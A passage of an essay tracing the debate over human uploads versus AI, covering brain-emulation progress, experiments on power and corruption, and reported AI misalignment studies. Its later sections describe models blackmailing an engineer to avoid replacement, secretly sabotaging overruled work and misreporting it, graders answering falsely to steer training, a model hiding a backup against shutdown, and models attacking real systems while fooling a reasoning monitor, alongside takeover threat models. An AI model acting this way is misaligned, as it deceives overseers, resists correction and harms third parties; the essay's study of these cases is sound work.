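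This is hard to combine with Salamon's hopes, because her 4,000 years of preparation require abundant hardware when the first upload starts, which Eckersley and Sandberg wanted to avoid. A slow arrival gives ordinary people more control over uploads but gives uploads less time to make AI safe. Which is better depends on whether one is more afraid of the transition to uploads or the later transition to AI.

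Eckersley and Sandberg also thought, more tentatively, that it might be safer to scan brains before anyone fully understood them. More people could then become uploads at the beginning, so a small group would be less likely to dominate. Engineers would also be less able to repair or improve the uploads, which may be an advantage at first.

The most original part of their analysis concerned computer security. An upload needs computer time as people need food and shelter. If owners can protect their computers, uploads can buy or rent what they need and live under something like ordinary law. But if computer time is easy to steal, whoever is best at breaking into machines can take over the computers other uploads live on and fill them with copies of their own supporters. The thief might also steal the uploads themselves, who would then be especially vulnerable to the repeated torture that Hanson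 had feared in 1994.

Their view on whether the technology should be open also depended on security. If uploads' computers could be made safe, they favoured open research and free software, so that no single group would control emulation. If the security weaknesses were deep and permanent, openness might only help attackers. They tentatively expected good security to be possible and recommended openness. Shulman's loyal copies would need the same security, because a saved state is of little use if an enemy can edit it.

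### The distance to a human brain

Shulman took the estimates in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap to mean that emulation might be feasible by the middle of the century. In 2000 Leitl had expected realistic models of nematode worms within fifteen years. The worm was a modest target, since it has only 302 neurons and biologists had published a map of them in 1986. By 2015 no model had reproduced a worm's full range of behaviour, partly because a map of connections doesn't record how strongly each one acts or how chemicals elsewhere in the body change its effect.

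Brain mapping has advanced much faster than simulation. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. That same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues used the diagram to build a computer model of the brain. When they activated the model's taste neurons, it correctly predicted many of the neurons that make a real fly start feeding. But they gave every neuron the same simple rule, and the model did not learn. It modelled how fly brains are wired, and nobody would expect it to share the habits of the fly whose brain was mapped.

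A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than 600,000 times as many as the fly. The most detailed large map of mammalian brain tissue published by April 2025 covered a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. A human brain is more than a million times that volume. Even with a map of a whole human brain, researchers would still face the modelling problem they have faced with the worm since 1986.

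The Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* brought researchers to Oxford in May to discuss the field again, with Sandberg among the organisers. By then, rapid progress in AI had led some people to ask whether emulation could be greatly accelerated. Chalmers had written in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him. A plan to upload people first looked more reasonable on that timetable than it does now.

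Yudkowsky was right in 2008 to doubt that uploads would come before AI, though AI didn't pull ahead in the way he described. Its developers trained very large artificial networks, loosely inspired by neurons, mostly on human writing, and did not need detailed brain scans. This also weakens the neuromorphic objection, since a push for emulation can hardly reveal how to build a technology that already exists. Brain data might still improve AI, but the harm would be smaller than the workshop's participants feared in 2011.

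The case for a push has weakened further because so little time remains for it to work. Unless governments hold back advanced AI for decades, ordinary neuroscience is very unlikely to produce a faithful human upload first. The remaining possibility, which Salamon mentioned briefly, is to use a limited AI to develop emulation and then rely on the uploads to help make a more advanced AI safe. The limited AI would have to solve problems that neuroscientists have failed to solve in forty years, and its makers would have to trust it to reconstruct a human mind without changing that mind to suit itself. They would also have to stop everyone else from using equally capable AIs to build the more advanced one first.

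## 2001 to 2026: testing the assumptions on people and on trained AI

Nobody has an upload to study, but researchers can use existing minds to test two factual claims from the early debate. One is that power corrupts people. The other, which Yudkowsky drew from evolutionary theory, is that a mind that did not evolve will have no selfishness of its own. Psychologists have since run many experiments on power, and AI companies have built minds that did not evolve, though not in the way Yudkowsky expected.

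### Leaders with money to divide

Bad people may be keener to get power, so bad behaviour among the powerful does not prove that power corrupts. Experimenters can get round this problem by assigning power at random, as Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues did, using real money, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015).

For their first experiment they recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and randomly chose 162 as leaders. Each leader had one or three anonymous followers in the same room and decided everyone's pay. By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower received 190. The leader could keep the default, give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take 50 extra points while the follower lost 60. Some leaders could also take 150 extra points while the follower lost 180, and every selfish choice reduced the group's total.

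| Estimated chance of a selfish choice | Without the 150-point option | With the 150-point option |
|---|---:|---:|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

The most powerful leaders were twice as likely to choose selfishly as the least powerful, but power may not have changed them. The 150-point option paid three times as much as the ordinary selfish one, so it may have tempted people who would always have acted selfishly for that much. And when a leader with three followers took 50 points, each follower lost only 20. Bendahan and colleagues accept that this may have made the choice feel less harmful.

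Their second experiment is better evidence that people abandon standards they hold. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked the students what a responsible leader should do, and about 3 per cent chose the selfish option. They announced the result, then had 168 leaders make fifteen decisions each. Seventy-two of the leaders gained two more followers after the fifth decision and the 150-point option after the tenth.

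The researchers then looked at the leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option. Among those whose power stayed the same, 47 per cent never took it in the last ten rounds, compared with only 19 per cent of those whose power grew. Control over just one stranger's pay was enough to make about half of these leaders break their own rule, and more power made this more common.

A personality test for honesty predicted who would behave well at first, but the effect of power was not measurably smaller in honest leaders. This is a problem for Lorrey's plan to screen the first uploads, since a panel could choose honest people and still see them get worse. Power increased selfish choices in leaders with low testosterone, and the effect was more than twice as large in those with high testosterone.

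Bendahan and colleagues explain the effect with a simple model. A leader who takes an amount *x* gets a benefit of:

*L* + *lx* − *c*(*p*) × max(*x* − *n*, 0)

Here *L* is what the leader starts with, *l* is the gain from each unit taken, and *n* is the most that other people consider fair. The discomfort of taking each unit beyond *n* is *c*(*p*), which falls as the leader's power *p* rises. If *l* is 1, a leader whose discomfort is 1.2 per unit will stop at the fair amount. If more power lowers the discomfort to 0.9, the same leader will take everything available, because each further unit brings more gain than discomfort.

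In this model, a small loss of restraint can cause a very large change in behavior. For an upload with no rivals, "everything available" could include the planet. But the model assumes that the thousandth unit is worth as much as the first and that taking it causes no more discomfort. Real people tire of luxuries, and most people who would take three dollars from a stranger would not take the stranger's house.

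### Whether power does this to everyone

*Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* (Mead et al., University of Melbourne, 2018) focuses particularly on the sense of entitlement in narcissism. The researchers told 206 people that they had scored best on some leadership tasks, then told half of them that they would be the boss of a group task and control its rewards. If the paper's conclusion is right, power can corrupt people without their noticing, because they come to think they deserve what they take. That is closer than the Swiss experiments to Yudkowsky's story of the would-be chief who sincerely overrates himself.

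Reviews of the wider research report more mixed results. Zhang and Wei (2023) combined 132 samples and found that people with more power behaved less ethically, while people with more status, meaning the respect of others, behaved more ethically. People can lose that respect, but an upload that had outgrown everyone else would have power without needing it.

Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, reviewed experiments that made people feel powerful for a short time. Across 106 results from 14,871 people, they found no significant overall effect on helping, giving or cooperating. The effect depended on whether other people could see the behaviour. When they could, power made people kinder by 0.75 standard deviations, a large effect. When nobody could see, it made them less kind by 0.37, though the margin of error just includes zero.

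These figures need some caution, because only 23 of the 106 results came from experiments in which the visibility was clear, and the published error ranges for several studies don't contain those studies' effects. Still, the pattern would be worrying for uploads, because one that thought a thousand times faster than its neighbours would do most things before anyone could look.

Power can also make people behave better. *Elevated power promotes prosocial behavior more than elevated status* (2025) gave 824 people imagined or assigned roles and found that those in high-power roles were more willing than those in high-status roles to help someone or prevent harm, even if it would damage their own reputation. In another group of 150, people who felt more powerful gave away more money anonymously. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a review of 813 samples and nearly 270,000 people,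 links power to better moods, more attention to rewards and less inhibited behaviour. This may help reconcile the mixed results, because if power mainly removes inhibitions, it could make greedy people greedier and free kind people to act on their kindness.

None of these experiments gave anyone close to the power that worried people on the mailing lists. The leaders in the second Swiss experiment were students who held power for a single session and earned about $59 on average. Larger temptations and years of habit might corrupt people much more. But conscience may restrain people more strongly when the harm is serious, and someone who already has everything gains little by taking more. The leaders did resemble an upload in that nobody could punish them.

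These results support Yudkowsky's claim about humans, but only as a tendency with many exceptions. A committee choosing someone to upload would want people like the 19 per cent who held out, and giving candidates real power over others would probably identify them better than asking about their principles. But the committee still wouldn't know whether someone who didn't abuse power for a few dollars would abuse it when there was far more to gain.

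### AI that learns from people

Yudkowsky argued that a designed mind would have no selfishness to remove, but he assumed that programmers would write its goals deliberately. Developers make today's language models by training a large artificial neural network to predict human writing, then using examples and rewards to shape it into an assistant. The result is not an upload, because it doesn't copy a particular person, but it also isn't the kind of AI Yudkowsky assumed, because developers don't write its goals line by line.

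If such a model protects itself, it may be imitating people or fictional machines from its training text, or developers may have accidentally rewarded similar behaviour. The model may also have inferred that it can't finish its task if somebody switches it off. Yudkowsky expected this last kind of self-protection from any capable AI.

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published experiments that Willison describes in *Agentic Misalignment*. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4 access to fictional emails implying that another AI would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Claude often tried to blackmail the engineer. Anthropic then tested 16 models in all and reported that other companies' models had the problem too.

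An AI that had never evolved threatened a human being to save itself. This seems to refute Yudkowsky, although some models gave a reason that he had allowed for. In one version, the AI was assigned the goal of serving American interests, and it argued that it could not do so if it were shut down. That reason explains why it tried to keep running, but not why it was willing to blackmail someone.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether Anthropic had caused such behaviour by accidentally rewarding it, either in safety training or while teaching other skills. They concluded that the main problem was that nearly all the safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations. When Claude instead had tools and faced a dramatic situation, it treated the emails as the start of a story and fell back on what it had learned about how AIs behave from human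 writing, probably including a good deal of science fiction.

One reason they thought so was that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had some other name, as if the safety training applied to a character called Claude. Another came from training models on invented stories about admirable AIs and documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

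This shows that stories about AI can change how a model acts. It doesn't quite show that such stories taught the model to blackmail, since it could also have learned this from the many people in human writing who protect themselves at others' expense. The evidence that reward was not the cause is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues found that further reinforcement learning continued to improve the models' behaviour, but that test rewarded harmlessness. Rewards for completing difficult tasks might have a different effect, and the researchers do not suggest that their methods would prevent it.

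They also compared ways of correcting the behaviour. The table gives the average rate of misconduct in three kinds of scenario, involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---:|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 3% |
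| A set of those examples about three times as large | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

The advice to people worked as well as the largest set of examples, with less than a twenty-eighth as much text, even though the AI in the advice was never tempted. This is a point in favour of Yudkowsky's plan to teach an AI the principles behind people's judgements, though his design was quite different.

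Anthropic's models stopped blackmailing people in these tests from Claude Opus 4.5 on. This may be partly because the models recognise that they are being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal signs of this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent.

### Misconduct on behalf of others

That figure appears in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, the follow-up to the 2025 study, by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026). They searched for new failures by testing models from six companies in simulated workplaces. In most cases where an AI worked against the people in charge, it was trying to protect somebody else.

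In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was working for a research team that planned to remove another AI's ability to say it withdrew its consent. Gemini had objected, and the team had overruled it. It interfered with the work in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11 of them. In one run it reported that everything had gone as planned, and admitted what it had done only when the project's leader asked direct questions. Only one of the eleven other models acted secretly, in a single run, though nearly all sometimes changed or stopped the work without permission but told the team.

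In another scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 believed that its company was publishing a misleading safety result. After managers dismissed its concerns and its attempt to contact outside auditors failed, it gave evidence to a frightened junior employee and helped her word a question to researchers at other companies. It warned her about the risk to her job and said it wouldn't ask her to sacrifice her career. People may well sympathise with Claude, but an AI that was equally sure of itself and mistaken would do the same things.

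The most careful experiment tested AIs that grade other AIs. Lynch and colleagues gave models records in which an AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example to help with mass surveillance, and asked whether the AI had complied. The correct answer was always no. When the researchers told the graders that developers would use each "no" to train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview answered wrongly 86 per cent of the time. When they said instead that a "yes" would be used to discourage compliance, its error rate fell to 17 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74 per cent to 3 per cent.

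The records were the same each time, so the graders were evidently changing their answers to influence the training. When the researchers explicitly let the graders decline, they usually did, but most of the Claude models still gave some false answers. Like the AI with fixed goals in Yudkowsky's dialogues, they were defending their values against change, sometimes on behalf of what one called "future versions of me".

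The behaviour looks more like a side effect of partly successful training than an imitation of frightened machines in fiction, because Claude was defending values that Anthropic had tried to teach it. Models from other companies gave wrong answers much less often, 1 to 14 per cent of the time. However, the researchers had chosen records involving refusals that Claude models tend to care about, and other models might cheat for other causes.

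One case did look like self-preservation for its own sake. In a simulation, Gemini had instructions to accept being shut down, but it made a backup of itself. When its operator objected, it removed the visible copy and secretly kept another. It wrote that it would be "proactive about my own continuity". Gemini could have learned that attitude from people or from stories about machines, and one case is not enough to tell which.

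Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and adjusted their scenarios until they found them, so their figures don't show how often models behave like this in ordinary use. In 12 of the 20 sabotage runs, Gemini's output also included a remark that it might be in a test. The results do establish that an AI can deceive the people in charge of it without anything like human ambition.

### Believing what suits the task

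Some failures have happened outside simulations. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5, which went furthest, published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

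Anthropic had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After looking more closely, it concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue. The evidence for bias is quite good. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 isolated pieces of evidence from the incident, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the original had been while it was trying to finish the exercise. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the system was real, the model more often admitted that it might do harm, but it usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was conclusive.

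This closely resembles the observer-biased belief that Yudkowsky thought only evolution would produce. He may still be right in a narrow sense, because Mythos 5 slanted its beliefs in favour of the task, not itself. But that did not make the people whose systems it attacked any safer. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other AIs or tried to hide what they had done, though its assessment leaves out a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported.

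The bias also made the model harder to supervise. Anthropic tested an automated monitor that checks a model's reasoning for sabotage or recklessness. The monitor would have missed what Mythos 5 did, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the system as simulated. Yudkowsky's self-deceived chief wins followers in much the same way.

Nobody knows where the bias came from. Anthropic found examples of it during reinforcement learning, but these did not become more common as training continued, which suggests that the rewards did not directly encourage it. People often rationalise in the writing that models learn from, so the models may also have learned it by imitation. More training on how to behave well reduced the bias. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer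 models.

The claim that a mind needs evolution to acquire such faults has therefore not held up for the AI that people have built. It may still hold for an AI whose makers write its goals themselves, but nobody has built one capable enough to test the claim. The faults also vary. Claude Opus 4.7 knew it was attacking a real company and wrongly assumed it had permission, but it became much less likely to attack when researchers added clues that it had no permission.

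### Would a person or an AI rule worse?

The argument over uploads has a more immediate form now, because a person might be able to get the kind of power den Otter wanted without becoming software, by using AI to take over the world. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which he called a rough research note, Tom Davidson leaned towards thinking that this would be worse than an AI taking over for itself.

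Like Yudkowsky in 2001, Davidson started from the selfishness that evolution built into people. People still often benefit from being selfish, whereas developers reward AIs for being honest and kind, and can watch them far more closely than any parent watches a child. He therefore expected the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average person.

But neither an average AI nor an average person would seize the world. Davidson pointed out that an AI that did so would probably be one whose training had failed, and that AIs might vary much more than people. If they do, the AIs that seize power could have worse values than the people who do, even if AIs have better values on average. As an example with invented numbers, suppose we score values so that higher is better, and the scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for people, and a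 mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 for AIs. If only minds that score below −2 seize power, the people who do so will average about −2.4 and the AIs about −3.6.

Davidson then argued that this picture is misleading, because whether a mind seizes power depends less on its ultimate values than on whether it respects laws and other people's control. Someone can want wonderful things for the world and still be willing to impose them. If respect for the rules had nothing to do with values, we could infer nothing from a takeover about the values of whoever carried it out, and the AIs in the example would still average 1 and the people 0. The two are probably partly related, since a company that failed to teach its AI restraint may also have failed to teach it kindness.

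People willing to seize the world are also more likely than others to be narcissistic, ruthless or cruel. Some might want revenge or enjoy other people's suffering, which Davidson thought much less likely in an AI. The leaders in the Swiss experiments were given power at random, so they were probably better than the people who would fight for it. Davidson did see one reason for hope: many bad people behave badly to get ahead, and a ruler who had already won might no longer need to.

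He also thought an AI would be less likely to make catastrophic mistakes, but a person who took its advice could avoid them just as well. An upload might need less advice, but it would keep any cruelty or resentment the original person had. On Davidson's account, that makes an uploaded tyrant one of the worst possibilities.

The weakest part of the case is its confidence in how nice AIs are. Davidson judged them mostly by how they behave in conversation, and Kutasov and colleagues later found that safety training based on conversations had not prepared Claude to act well on its own. Davidson had himself warned that developers would increasingly train AIs on automated tasks, which reward making progress and ignoring anything that doesn't serve the task, and that an AI with such drives might fill the future with things of no value to anyone. In its security exercise, Mythos 5 behaved very much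 like an AI with those drives. It was neither cruel nor vengeful, but a mind like that would not leave people what they need to live.

In January 2026 four veterans of the Extropians list met online to argue about AI again. According to Mindplex, whose reporter firmly sides with the transhumanists, Max More stressed the danger of *not* building it, saying that everyone alive is dying of old age and AI could help. He, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards to Yudkowsky's demand for something close to certainty. They also thought people could build defences against particular dangers, such as vaccines against engineered diseases, without controlling everything.

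Yudkowsky now regards Friendly AI as a failed project. Today's models fail the test he set in 1999, when he refused to trust any mind whose source code he could not see. Developers can read every number in the network but understand little of what the numbers do, so in this respect AI has lost its advantage over uploads. Some of the others hoped that these models would help build a more transparent kind of AI.

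The discussion also covered the old alternative that, if nobody can make powerful AI safe, perhaps people should enhance their own brains to keep pace with it. Yudkowsky was sceptical of that too. He wants an international treaty against building superintelligence, under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. Vita-More told the others, who had known one another for decades, that they were all good people but were not aligned.
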